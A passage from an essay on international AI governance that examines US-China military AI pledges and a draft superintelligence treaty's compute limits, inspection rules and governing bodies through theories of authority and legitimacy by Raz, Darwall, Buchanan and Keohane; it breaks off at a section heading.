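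When a government uses military AI against its own people, human control can itself be the danger. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, and other commanders led the soldiers in. His refusal did not save the demonstrators, but rulers have had to worry that others might refuse too. Drones and surveillance systems that follow orders would remove that worry. The ruler would remain in full control of the AI, as the pledges require, but his people would be less safe.

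Americans have argued about this too. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they wanted to do neither, and that a private company should not set the military's rules. Americans who fear government surveillance can at least sue, vote or read about the dispute in a newspaper, whereas Chinese citizens have far fewer ways to object.

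A government's survival and its people's survival conflict most when the government is about to fall. In March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power stations, which the German people would need after the defeat. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked against the order, and many officials and officers did not carry it out. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke later described a milder form of this problem as gambling for resurrection. A leader who will lose office anyway may prolong a hopeless war because he benefits if his luck turns, while his people bear the harm if it does not.

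### What citizens fear

Opinion polls give some idea of which dangers citizens would want a pact to cover. The closest match to the Shenzhen understanding is a poll that Ipsos ran for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in December 2018. Ipsos asked roughly 500 to 1,000 people online in each of 26 countries about weapons that would choose and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty per cent of respondents in China and 52 per cent in the United States opposed them. Opinion may have changed since the war in Ukraine made drones familiar.

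A newer American poll had similar results. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 American adults whether the government should ever use AI to choose the target of a military strike. Forty-eight per cent said never, while 24 per cent would allow it. But more of them worried about dangers at home, with 77 per cent fearing that AI would cause political chaos and 71 per cent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, conducted in April 2023, 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

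Chinese respondents are much less fearful of AI in general. In 2019 the polling company Gallup interviewed more than 150,000 people in 142 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Only 9 per cent in China thought that AI would mostly do harm over the next 20 years, against 47 per cent in North America. The gap remained in 2024, when Ipsos surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries. In China 83 per cent saw more benefits than drawbacks in products that use AI, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

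Some of this difference is probably real, since many Chinese people have seen technology improve their lives very quickly. Some may come from the survey method, because online panels in China reach mainly educated people in cities, and people who live under censorship may hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. Still, the 2018 result suggests that people can be optimistic about AI and also want a person to decide whom to kill.

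None of these polls measured how much danger people would accept to keep their government in power or their country in the lead, though official policy in both capitals depends on some answer.

### How much risk looks worth taking

A simple model shows how much the answer matters. Suppose a government can either race to build a powerful military AI or comply with a pact that forbids it. Racing is worth V if all goes well. With probability c, it ends in a catastrophe that costs L. Complying is worth R. The expected value of racing is (1 − c)V − cL, so racing looks better than complying when:

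c < (V − R)/(V + L)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula, and V is 10 throughout.

| What the government believes | R | L | Racing looks better if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying is safe and fairly rewarding | 5 | 100 | about 4.5% |
| Complying would end the regime | −40 | 100 | about 45% |
| Complying would end the regime, and nothing else matters | −40 | 40 | 100% |

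A government in the first row would stop racing if it saw a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. In the second row, the danger to the world is the same, but the government expects the pact to destroy the government itself, so it would accept a two-in-five risk of disaster. The government in the third row cares only about its own rule. It would lose no more in a catastrophe than by complying, so it would race unless disaster were certain.

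The second row could describe either country. A Chinese leader might fear that inspectors would expose the party's secrets, or that falling behind would leave China at America's mercy. An American leader might believe that a Chinese lead in AI would end American freedom. Officials who say their country must dominate or perish are in effect arguing for a much higher tolerance of risk.

Gauthier's inequality measured whether a government could trust its rival enough to keep an agreement. The problem here would remain even if both sides were honest, but a reckless rival makes it worse because complying no longer removes the danger. Take a government in the first row that puts the risk at 10 per cent if both countries race. Mutual racing is worth −1 to it, so it would comply if the other side did too. If the rival racing alone has a probability b of causing catastrophe, complying while it races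 is worth 5 − 105b. This falls below −1 once b passes about 5.7 per cent, and the government would then join a race that it considers disastrous.

The model is crude. Governments seldom know c even roughly, and the people within a government can fare differently. One number may not be able to describe both the fall of a party and the death of a country. But the gap between the first two rows does not depend on exact figures. If a government believes that compliance would end its hold on power, a large risk will look acceptable to it.

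### Two disagreements with different remedies

Governments with the same values can still disagree about what to do. Suppose two governments both fit the first row, but one puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other at 10. Racing is worth 7.8 to the first and −1 to the second. They may accuse each other of recklessness or scaremongering even though they disagree only about a fact. Trump's dismissal of catastrophe fears as a "sick conspiracy" and Xi's insistence on human control may partly reflect this kind of disagreement. Joint testing, shared accident reports and independent research could narrow such disagreements.

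The other disagreement is about what has to survive. The Communist Party cannot learn from an experiment that its rule is worth less than it thinks, nor can an American president learn from one that coming second is tolerable, so a negotiator has to make compliance less frightening. An American promise not to seek to change China's system could do this, if Beijing believed it. In the model, it would raise R from −40 towards 5 and lower the risk that China was prepared to run from about 45 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. China could similarly reassure the United States by accepting limits on its own military AI that American inspectors could check, so that an American pause would not look like surrender.

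Such reassurance makes everyone safer from a catastrophe, but its drawbacks fall mainly on people who had no part in the negotiations. A promise to leave a political system alone is welcome to those who run it, but less so to a dissident who hoped for pressure from abroad. Hart noted that a society can survive while leaving some of its members unprotected, and a pact that reassures a frightened government may likewise leave some of that government's citizens unprotected.

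### Whether the overlap is enough

A defender of these pledges could answer that a pact needs only overlapping interests. Nobody has to ask whether Xi wants human control to protect the party or the people of Shanghai, because an accidental nuclear war would destroy both. Criminal law similarly forbids murder whether people refrain out of conscience or fear of prison.

This answer is nearly sufficient for the nuclear pledge. What rulers need and what their people need overlap about as much as they could, and following the rule would weaken neither government, so the Lima statement was worth making without settling what security means.

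The answer works less well for military AI in general. The overlap there covers accidents between the two countries, such as the near-attack on the cargo ship, but not what a government does to its own people with machines it fully controls. The overlap can also shrink without warning, because a government that fits the first row in a quiet year may fit the second after a lost battle or a mass uprising, when the rule is most needed. Criminal law has police and courts to deal with people who no longer have their own reasons to obey, but the understanding reached in Shenzhen has no such enforcement.

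Rulers might still be able to make a pledge in calm times that would hold in a crisis, if they were willing to specify which humans must be involved. One person alone in a command post would satisfy the Lima sentence as written. American missile crews already follow a stricter rule that requires two officers to act together, though it does not apply to the president who gives the order. A pact that required several people to agree before any AI system could begin a major attack would protect populations against a desperate leader as well as a faulty machine, but it would limit the power of the leaders who would have to sign it.

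## A draft superintelligence treaty: whether its rules have authority

The pledges about military AI leave each government to judge its own compliance. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would be much stricter. An international body would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system, and could lower the limit later. The preamble starts from alarm that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people", so the treaty would be a very pure survival pact.

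The body might lower the limit even though a government thinks the old one was safe. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of when someone who disagrees with a rule ought to obey it.

### What the draft would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft bars member states from building it or letting anyone in their territory do so. Because nobody can reliably predict how capable a system will be before training it, the draft limits the computation used in training. It measures this computation in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs.

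| Size of the training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned, with the same exception |

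These limits are low enough that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times the largest amount of computation the draft would normally allow, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Companies could keep running those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose low limits partly because training methods improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit would permit increasingly dangerous systems. For the same reason, the draft restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

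Each government would also have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be too slow for large computations.

Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use would help verify what the registered chips were doing. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. That is a strange gap in a treaty between governments that distrust each other, although both would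 also keep spying.

Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall. The technical body could propose new limits, and either Council member could veto them. When delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the change would lapse unless the Council approved it. Each Council member also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so a government might claim that it could cancel an emergency order on the first day. The draft should specify whether it can.

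A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Members would normally not sell AI chips to countries that never joined. Members could act against any country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. They would normally start with sanctions, and could resort to sabotage or military strikes if nothing else worked.

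An earlier version of the treaty accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked for concrete proposals. The summary that MIRI published in May 2026 keeps the same limits. Scher and colleagues admitted that governments lacked the political will to adopt their treaty, and Trump's rejection in Shenzhen of global AI regulation suggests that the American government still lacks it.

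### Raz on when to obey

Raz set out his service conception of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The basic idea is that an authority earns its position by serving the people it directs. He later modified and defended this conception, as he explains in *The Problem of Authority*.

Suppose a pilot tells a passenger to sit down and fasten his seat belt, although the sky outside his window is clear. Raz's account has four main parts:

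- The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons its subjects already have. The passenger does not want to break his neck or land on his neighbour. It would be an abuse to make him sit down so that the crew could sell him perfume.
- The normal justification thesis holds that a directive normally binds someone if he would act better on his own reasons by following it than by relying on his own judgement. The pilot has radar and reports from aircraft ahead, while the passenger has a window.
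- The pre-emption thesis holds that the directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons and should not simply be added to them. If the passenger weighs the pilot's instruction against the clear sky and his stiff legs, he is reopening a question the pilot has already considered, and over many flights he will do worse.
- The independence condition limits authority to matters where it is more important to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. The pilot may be a superb judge of character, but she has no authority over whom the passenger marries.

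If all this holds, the passenger has a content-independent reason to sit down, and he ought to do it even if the air turns out to be smooth.

### Lowering a training limit

Suppose inspectors find that someone has invented a training method that needs only a seventh of the usual computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced computation by about that much. The Director-General lowers the limit from 10^24 operations to 1.4 × 10^23 to keep the same level of ability out of reach. One government has already paid for a training run of 5 × 10^23 operations, and its scientists think the run is safe.

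The technical body probably knows more than most governments, because it can examine the code, data and results of monitored training runs in every member country. This gives Brazil, for example, a good reason to defer to it. The United States and China have much less reason, because they have leading laboratories of their own and the draft requires the technical body to tell them everything it learns.

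Even a well-informed government needs to coordinate with others. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so any precise limit is partly a choice. If every government picked its own limit, each would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to raise its own. A common limit set slightly too low may serve them all better than a perfect limit that only one of them observes.

A government in a race is also a poor judge of whether its own training run is safe. It has spent money on the run and fears falling behind, so it will tend to find arguments that the run is harmless. Surgeons generally don't operate on their own children because they may be unable to correct for a bias they know they have, and the same may be true of a government.

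Suppose, for illustration, that ten of every hundred proposed training runs are dangerous. Using its own judgement, the government would let four of the dangerous runs go ahead and wrongly stop three safe ones. The technical body would let one dangerous run go ahead and wrongly stop nine safe ones. If the harm from letting a dangerous run go ahead is L and the harm from stopping a safe one is S, the total harm is 4L + 3S when the government decides for itself and L + 9S when it defers. The government does better by deferring whenever L is more than twice S. The technical body makes more mistakes in total, ten against seven, but Raz's test is which course serves the government's reasons better, and one catastrophe can matter more than many cancelled projects.

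The government should not defer in some cases. If the Director-General lowered the limit to help one country's companies, the order would not rest on reasons the members share. If a rival openly ignored the new limit, much of the benefit of coordination would be lost.

An order might also contain an obvious slip, such as ten missing zeros. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If exactly one of the figures in a sum has a fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong, but an error of thousands may stay hidden until someone adds the figures again. He left open whether clearly mistaken directives are binding. A government could at least disregard one without redoing all the technical body's work, and having to redo that work would defeat the purpose of having an authority.

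The case is harder when the government has evidence that the technical body lacks, for example that the new method fails in large systems. Normally the government should show the evidence to the Director-General and wait, because the emergency order lasts only 30 days and the government loses little by waiting if its rivals wait too.

### Whether survival is reason enough

Raz's test counts every reason a subject has, including self-interested ones, so mutual fear might give a rule authority even between governments that despise each other. This argument would go further than Gauthier's, which explained why a self-interested government might keep an agreement it had made. Raz's theory could explain why it should follow a later order that it thinks mistaken. A government has these reasons whether or not it cares about them, so signing cynically would not make it any less bound.

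Scherz objects in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* that self-regarding reasons cannot ground authority by themselves. She imagines being stranded alone on an island where loudspeakers issue well-informed commands. She might be foolish to ignore them, but she would wrong nobody. On her view, authority requires either some form of authorisation by the person subject to it or reasons that concern other people.

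A dangerous training run differs from a mistake on a desert island because it could kill people who had no say in it. Survival can therefore support authority even on Scherz's view, but mainly through the survival of others. Scherz quotes Raz's statement that public authority rests ultimately on "the moral duty which individuals owe their fellow humans". A country that could shelter its own population from an escaped AI system would still have reason to obey the limit. If this is right, a survival pact's authority depends on the value of other people's lives, although its members may have signed out of fear for their own.

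Reasons other than survival also matter. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some beneficial AI, and people also die when a cancer drug is delayed. A technical body that thought only about extinction would treat S as almost nothing and stop far too much. Under the dependence thesis, it should consider the patients as well. The draft partly answers this worry by letting the body exempt medical technology and self-driving cars from the usual limits.

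### Whose reasons count

S also depends on whose losses it measures. For a ruler who expects to lose power if the country falls behind, a cancelled training run might be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. S would then be more than half of L, and judging by his own losses, he would do better to ignore the technical body. For most of his people, the same cancelled run might mean only somewhat slower economic growth.

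Scherz compares different ways of thinking about a state. If a state is an institution that exists to serve its citizens, its reasons come from theirs. If it is a people acting together, its economic ambitions count as its own reasons, but it still has duties to individual citizens and to other peoples. On either view, a ruler's private interest, such as staying in office, does not count as a reason for the state. This helps the case for the treaty, because fear for the regime was the strongest reason to accept a large risk of disaster.

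Besson (2010), in *Theorizing the Sources of International Law*, similarly treats the legitimacy of international law as its justification for imposing exclusionary reasons on its subjects. Like the pilot's instruction, these reasons displace some of the considerations a subject would otherwise weigh. In an earlier article subtitled "Lifting the State Veil", she argued that people should look behind the state to the individuals whom international law also affects. For a training limit, those individuals would include an engineer whose research becomes illegal and a family who would die in a catastrophe.

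In practice, however, the technical body would learn what a country needs mainly from its government. An authoritarian government might present the ruling party's fears as the people's interests, and a democratic one might do the same with the fears of its largest AI companies.

### Authority in pieces

Raz accepted that, on his account, authority can vary by person and by subject. A pharmacologist who knows more about drugs than the regulators may not be bound by some of their safety rules, although her neighbours are. This could be disastrous for the treaty, because the countries with the most expertise are also the ones whose training runs matter most. The United States might say that its scientists understand AI better than the technical body does, and that the limit therefore binds Rwanda but not the United States.

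John Tasioulas applied Raz's theory to international law in 2010 and considered the similar idea that the United States might be exempt from public international law. According to Scherz, he rejected it because states also have reasons to respect the self-determination of other peoples, and can hardly do so without a network of universally binding rules. The same reply applies to a training limit. American experts cannot make Americans safe if Chinese experts claim the same exemption, just as a racing driver who ignores red lights is still in danger from other racing drivers who ignore them too.

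Tasioulas accepts that authority can vary between states and between areas of law, while Scherz allows it to vary only between areas of law. She argues that an institution must bind all the states under it equally, because a rule that exempts some of them is unreliable for everyone.

The draft's rules may not all have equal authority. The technical body has a strong case for setting a common training limit, since somebody has to, but a weaker case for deciding what scientists may study. The draft would even forbid them to teach or publish prohibited research. A government could reasonably think itself bound by the training limit but not by every restriction on research. However, a better training method can make the limit obsolete, so a government that followed only the rules it found convincing might undermine even those.

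The draft also gives states unequal power over emergency limits. After 30 days, either the United States or China could end a limit by refusing to approve it, while every other member would have to accept their decision. The emergency power would therefore have its most lasting effect on countries that are less likely to build superintelligence.

### Expertise and the right to command

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that Raz's theory confuses good advice with authority. In an example quoted in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011), he supposes that he would provide better for his retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. He might be imprudent to ignore her, but she has no right to his obedience.

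Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) explains the difference with the example of a man standing on someone's foot. He might move because he sees that pain is bad, or because he accepts that the foot's owner is entitled to demand it. In the second case, he is answerable to her if he stays. Darwall thinks authority always involves this accountability, and he argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz's thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind". A government that exceeded the lowered limit might therefore be reckless without having disobeyed anyone entitled to command it.

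Raz agreed that the financial expert has no authority but denied that she meets his test. McBride explains that once she has named the best fund, her client knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so he can act on what he now believes and has no need to obey her. Raz thought instructions were different when they coordinate people or draw a precise line where the boundary is vague.

Setting the training limit takes both expert opinion and a decision. Governments can treat the news about the new training method as advice. But until the Director-General acts, there is no fact about whether the common limit is 1.4 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^23. Somebody has to choose a figure, and that choice gives members a new reason to follow it.

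This still does not explain why the treaty's technical body, rather than another, may choose the figure. A rival institute in Geneva could pick an equally sensible one. Scherz discusses this as the reverse entailment problem, which is that a duty to do something does not give authority to whoever tells you to do it. The treaty would solve the problem for governments that had agreed to let the technical body decide, but the body's authority would then come from their consent rather than its expertise.

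Countries that stayed out of the treaty would have given no such consent. Darwall's example suggests that a people endangered by a foreign training run could still demand that it stop, with or without a treaty, much as someone whose foot is being stepped on can demand that the other person move. That alone would not oblige a country outside the treaty to accept the Director-General's exact figure.

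### Fairness as a reason

Scott Hershovitz, an American legal philosopher, makes a related objection in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*. He argues that Raz's normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. People value a fair vote partly because it treats them as equals, even if a clever official would have made a better decision. A country with no seat on the Council surely has a complaint even if the technical body chose good limits, but under Raz's test it might seem to have none.

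Tasioulas and others reply that fairness can be one of the reasons included in the test. Hershovitz objected that almost any theory of legitimacy would then fit inside Raz's. Scherz, in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, likewise concludes that Raz's theory either misses the value of fair procedures or fails to specify which reasons matter. This is a serious weakness in a general theory of government, but it matters less for a survival pact, whose members have already named survival as their most important reason. They would still have to decide how much weight to give fairness.

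### When experts disagree

Raz also thought that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby's *The Service Conception* discusses whether this is a further condition of reliable belief, and Placani's *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises Raz's theory because of it. The passenger can trust the pilot because aviation authorities test and license pilots, and pilots have landed safely millions of times. Nobody has a comparable record of preventing disasters involving superintelligence.

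The experts also disagree about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The Chinese or US government could reasonably ask how it can know that the Director-General judges the risk better than its own scientists.

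The technical body could earn some trust on smaller questions. The draft allows it to test models trained within the limits, so it could publish predictions of what models of a given size would be able to do and let governments see how often they were right. A good record would be evidence that the body understood how computation affects ability, which is much of what it needs to know to set a limit, though it would not establish how likely extinction is.

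Coordination also requires only limited agreement. Drivers who disagree about how fast is safe still benefit from a single speed limit, and would hardly need one if they all chose the same speed anyway. But they have to agree that cars can kill people. Similarly, if a government had good grounds to think that AI could not escape control at all, the treaty's limit would solve no problem for it, and on Raz's account it would have little reason to accept the technical body's authority.

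A government would not have good grounds if it simply refused to look at the evidence, because Raz's condition concerns what people are able to know. A government that called the danger a conspiracy would at least have to examine the tests. But if the tests left room for honest doubt, the technical body would have a weaker claim to authority over governments that doubted the danger than over those that accepted it, and the doubters might be training the largest systems.

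## The draft treaty's governing bodies: whether they have a right to rule

Expert knowledge and the need for a common limit may give governments good reason to follow the draft treaty's technical body, but they do not explain why that body, under a Council of two governments, should be the one to give orders. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for such questions, with bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) in mind. On their account, a legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations. The people and states under it have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, and those reasons do not depend on what a particular rule says.

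### Why a useful body may have no right to rule

Suppose a gang charges the shops in a street for protection and does keep burglars away. A shopkeeper might do better by following all the gang's instructions than by weighing each one, but he could still ask what right the gang has to give them. Buchanan and Keohane make the same point about institutions. Self-interest can be a reason to treat an institution's rules as binding, but calling the institution legitimate is a moral claim, which may be true even when the rules do not serve everybody's interests.

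They also think that self-interest often cannot settle which institution to support. Hardly anyone cares which side of the road people drive on, so nobody asks whether the rule is legitimate. But governments that all want a body to regulate trade will prefer different bodies because their interests and moral views differ. The same would be true of AI. India might want a limit on training as much as China does and still refuse to accept one set by a Council on which only China and the United States sit. To win India's support, the Council's defenders would need reasons that India could accept as fair.

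Moral support may also last longer. Interests change and threats lose credibility, but people who think an institution deserves their support may stay loyal when it no longer benefits them. The draft's restrictions might have to last for decades. David Abecassis, who helped write it, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals who face an urgent common threat. The United States and the Soviet Union formed such a coalition against Germany and were rivals again within a few years of winning.

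Buchanan and Keohane say only that moral support may be more stable. Moral commitments can fade too, as the summit declarations after Bletchley suggest, and the wish to avoid extinction is steadier than most interests. But if a government stops believing that a particular limit protects it, a sense that the limit was made fairly could keep it from leaving the treaty.

The moral standard for supporting an institution must not be too high. Governments disagree about justice, so if they supported only fully just institutions, they would support none, and they would lose the institutions they need to make the world more just.

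### Three tests that fall short

International lawyers have often held that an institution is legitimate if states consented to it. Buchanan and Keohane reply that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. When such a government consents, "there is no legitimacy to transfer". On this argument, China's signature might be indispensable to the treaty without adding to the Council's right to rule.

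Defenders of state consent could say it protects weak countries from strong ones, whatever one thinks of their governments. Buchanan and Keohane answer that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states are generally safer with powerful states inside institutions than outside them. Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, thinks this answer dismisses the defence too quickly. Whether weak states are better off inside is disputed, and one can value consent as a protection without admiring every government that gives it.

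The draft treaty supports his objection. Only the Council can amend it, and amendments take effect once the Council's members agree. Other member states may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. Kenya could sign the treaty and be bound by a much stricter version five years later. Requiring most member states to consent to amendments would protect Kenya without giving any single tyranny a veto.

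Consent seems a stronger basis for a right to rule if only the consent of democracies counts, but Buchanan and Keohane do not think it is enough even then. A weak democracy hardly joins the WTO freely if staying out would be too damaging. Voters also have little influence over officials separated from them by a long chain of delegation. And democratic governments answer to their own citizens, not to everyone their decisions affect.

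All of this would apply to the Netherlands. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Under the draft, it could not sell these machines for making AI chips, even to another member country, unless Washington and Beijing both agreed. Dutch voters who objected could vote out their government, but that government would have no seat on the Council. If the Netherlands stayed out of the treaty, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips.

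The most demanding test would require that everyone in the world have an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane reject it because no political structure exists to make that possible, and there is no worldwide public that debates common problems and accepts common decisions. A federation of existing states would not help, since many of them are undemocratic. Democracy worth having also needs a free press and checks on officials, which take much longer to build than a voting system.

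### What the standard requires

Buchanan and Keohane keep something from each of these ideas in what they call the Complex Standard:

- Minimal moral acceptability: The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, namely physical security, basic liberty (which at least rules out slavery) and subsistence.
- Comparative benefit: It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better.
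- Institutional integrity: Its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals.
- Democratic consent: It is presumably illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it.
- Openness: It must answer for its conduct, justify its main policies in public, and give outsiders the information they need to challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to.

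The three substantive tests, rights, benefit and integrity, are matters of degree. An institution that failed one or two of them might still be legitimate if the alternative were grim, nothing better were available, and it were able and willing to improve. Keohane (2007), in *Governance and Legitimacy*, is stricter about rights and benefit, and calls any regime that fails either test illegitimate.

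### Human rights: the body's conduct and its members'

The rights test mainly concerns what an institution does itself. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Keohane says that international bodies never commit massive violations of human rights themselves but sometimes allow others to, as in Rwanda. He thinks that they deserve severe criticism for this but do not become illegitimate. China's treatment of the Uyghurs would therefore not count against the technical body, nor would an unlawful American drone strike. (Whether membership would improve an abusive government's standing is a separate question.)

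This division is less clear when a body relies on its members to enforce its rules. Suppose the technical body classifies a line of research as prohibited, and an engineer in Hangzhou continues it. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview her while her own government observed, and their findings would go to the Council. A Chinese court might then sentence her to fifteen years in prison after a trial lasting one morning.

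China would have violated her rights, but the technical body would have defined her offence and helped gather the evidence. The treaty would also have obliged China to punish her. Scher and colleagues say penalties should be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but their text does not require a fair trial. It protects whistleblowers in much more detail than suspects. Many countries refuse to extradite a suspect who might face execution. The technical body could likewise withhold evidence from any government that did not guarantee a fair trial.

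Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument that the treaty would be better than the present course, but it would not excuse the body's part in an unfair trial, because the treaty could stop dangerous research without unfair trials.

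Military force raises a harder problem. A member that attacked a foreign data centre would have to publish the attack's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The Council would review the attack afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

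Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, treat the legitimacy of decisions to use force across borders as a separate subject. In 2004 they proposed that a state planning a preventive attack should present its evidence to an international body beforehand and face an impartial review afterwards. The draft treaty provides for a review afterwards, but not an impartial one. The training limit passes the rights test easily, because nobody has a basic human right to train a very large AI model. The powers over researchers and military force would pass only with safeguards that the draft lacks.

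### Comparative benefit when everyone might die

A body that prevented human extinction would provide about as large a benefit as any institution could. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. If that is right, almost any treaty that worked would be better than none. But the test also requires comparing the treaty with other feasible treaties. In his lecture, Keohane judged Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe illegitimate largely because Mugabe had earlier governed the country much better, which showed that a better government was possible.

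Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent with no treaty and 2 per cent under the draft. A rival treaty has the same limits but adds seven countries to the Council, and the risk under it is 2.5 per cent because nine governments decide more slowly than two. The draft then removes eight percentage points of risk and the rival seven and a half, so nearly all of the draft's benefit comes from having a treaty, and only half a point comes from limiting the Council to two governments.

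The remaining half a point is still enormous, since half a per cent of the world's population is about 40 million people. Someone who simply multiplied probabilities by lives would always choose the faster Council, and the same reasoning would justify dropping almost any safeguard that slowed a decision down. When the danger is great, a governing body can easily pass the comparative benefit test, and people are tempted to ignore all the other tests.

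One good answer to this is that nobody can measure such a risk to within half a point, so the figure of 40 million lives comes mostly from the assumptions. Another is Buchanan and Keohane's point that legitimacy should not be confused with optimal efficiency. An institution's claim suffers if an alternative is significantly better, but people may accept a slightly slower body for the sake of fairness. Scher and colleagues say they require only a few governments to agree on changes because this allows speed and flexibility. That is a good reason for a small emergency committee, but a weaker one for letting two governments rewrite the whole treaty.

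Karlsson Schaffer objects that Buchanan and Keohane do not say whose benefit counts. His example is an institution to prevent irregular migration, which might please governments in rich and poor countries but harm the migrants. This is less of a problem when the benefit is survival, which nearly everyone would share. But the burdens would fall unevenly. The Netherlands would lose control over some of ASML's sales, and several thousand AI researchers might have to find other work, while the United States and China would gain power over everyone else's chips.

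The result also depends on the size of the danger, which is disputed. A government that thought the risk was negligible would see mainly lost medicines and slower growth. The draft's bodies therefore clearly pass this test if the danger is as great as the drafters believe, but it is more doubtful that they pass if a sceptic is right.

### Integrity: inspecting the two strongest members

Buchanan and Keohane's main example of an institution without integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN bodies in charge did not follow their own accountability procedures. They also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons.

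The treaty's governing bodies do not exist yet, so they have no record to examine. But Buchanan and Keohane also presume an institution illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine its own goals. The draft has this fault because it aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, yet the two countries most likely to build it could each veto an inspection of their own sites.

The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a much better rule on vetoes. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it. The draft could adopt the same rule for a larger Council, or bar members from voting on inspections of their own territory. Even if spying made up for some of the blocked inspections, the veto would give other countries a lasting reason to think the limits were really meant for them.

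### Whether democracies could keep consenting

The draft also does poorly on democratic consent. At first, the United States would be the only democracy on the Council. Every three years the Council would invite all members to a conference to review the treaty, but the conference could not change anything. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty that established an institution. The draft does not provide for this, and a country could leave only by giving up its most valuable AI hardware.

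Karlsson Schaffer finds the consent requirement incoherent. He argues that if weak democracies have no real choice and their voters have little influence, it is unclear why their consent should be necessary. He also asks how to weigh India's consent against Iceland's, and what to do when democracies disagree.

Buchanan and Keohane could reply that refusal is better evidence than consent. Workers who badly need their wages may stay in a job whether or not they think it fair, so if they walk out, something is probably wrong. Similarly, the consent of thirty democracies would prove little about the Council, but their refusal would be a serious warning. The reply does not settle how to count India and Iceland, though a presumption may not need an exact formula. It also gives a reason to object to the draft's rules on leaving, which make refusal so difficult that states might stay in even if they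 had serious objections.

One state's refusal to consent does not necessarily make an institution illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane say that a body set up to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy just because a democracy waging such a war objected to it. By the same reasoning, the treaty's bodies would not become illegitimate just because the American government withdrew its consent so that it could build superintelligence itself.

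### Secrecy and outside criticism

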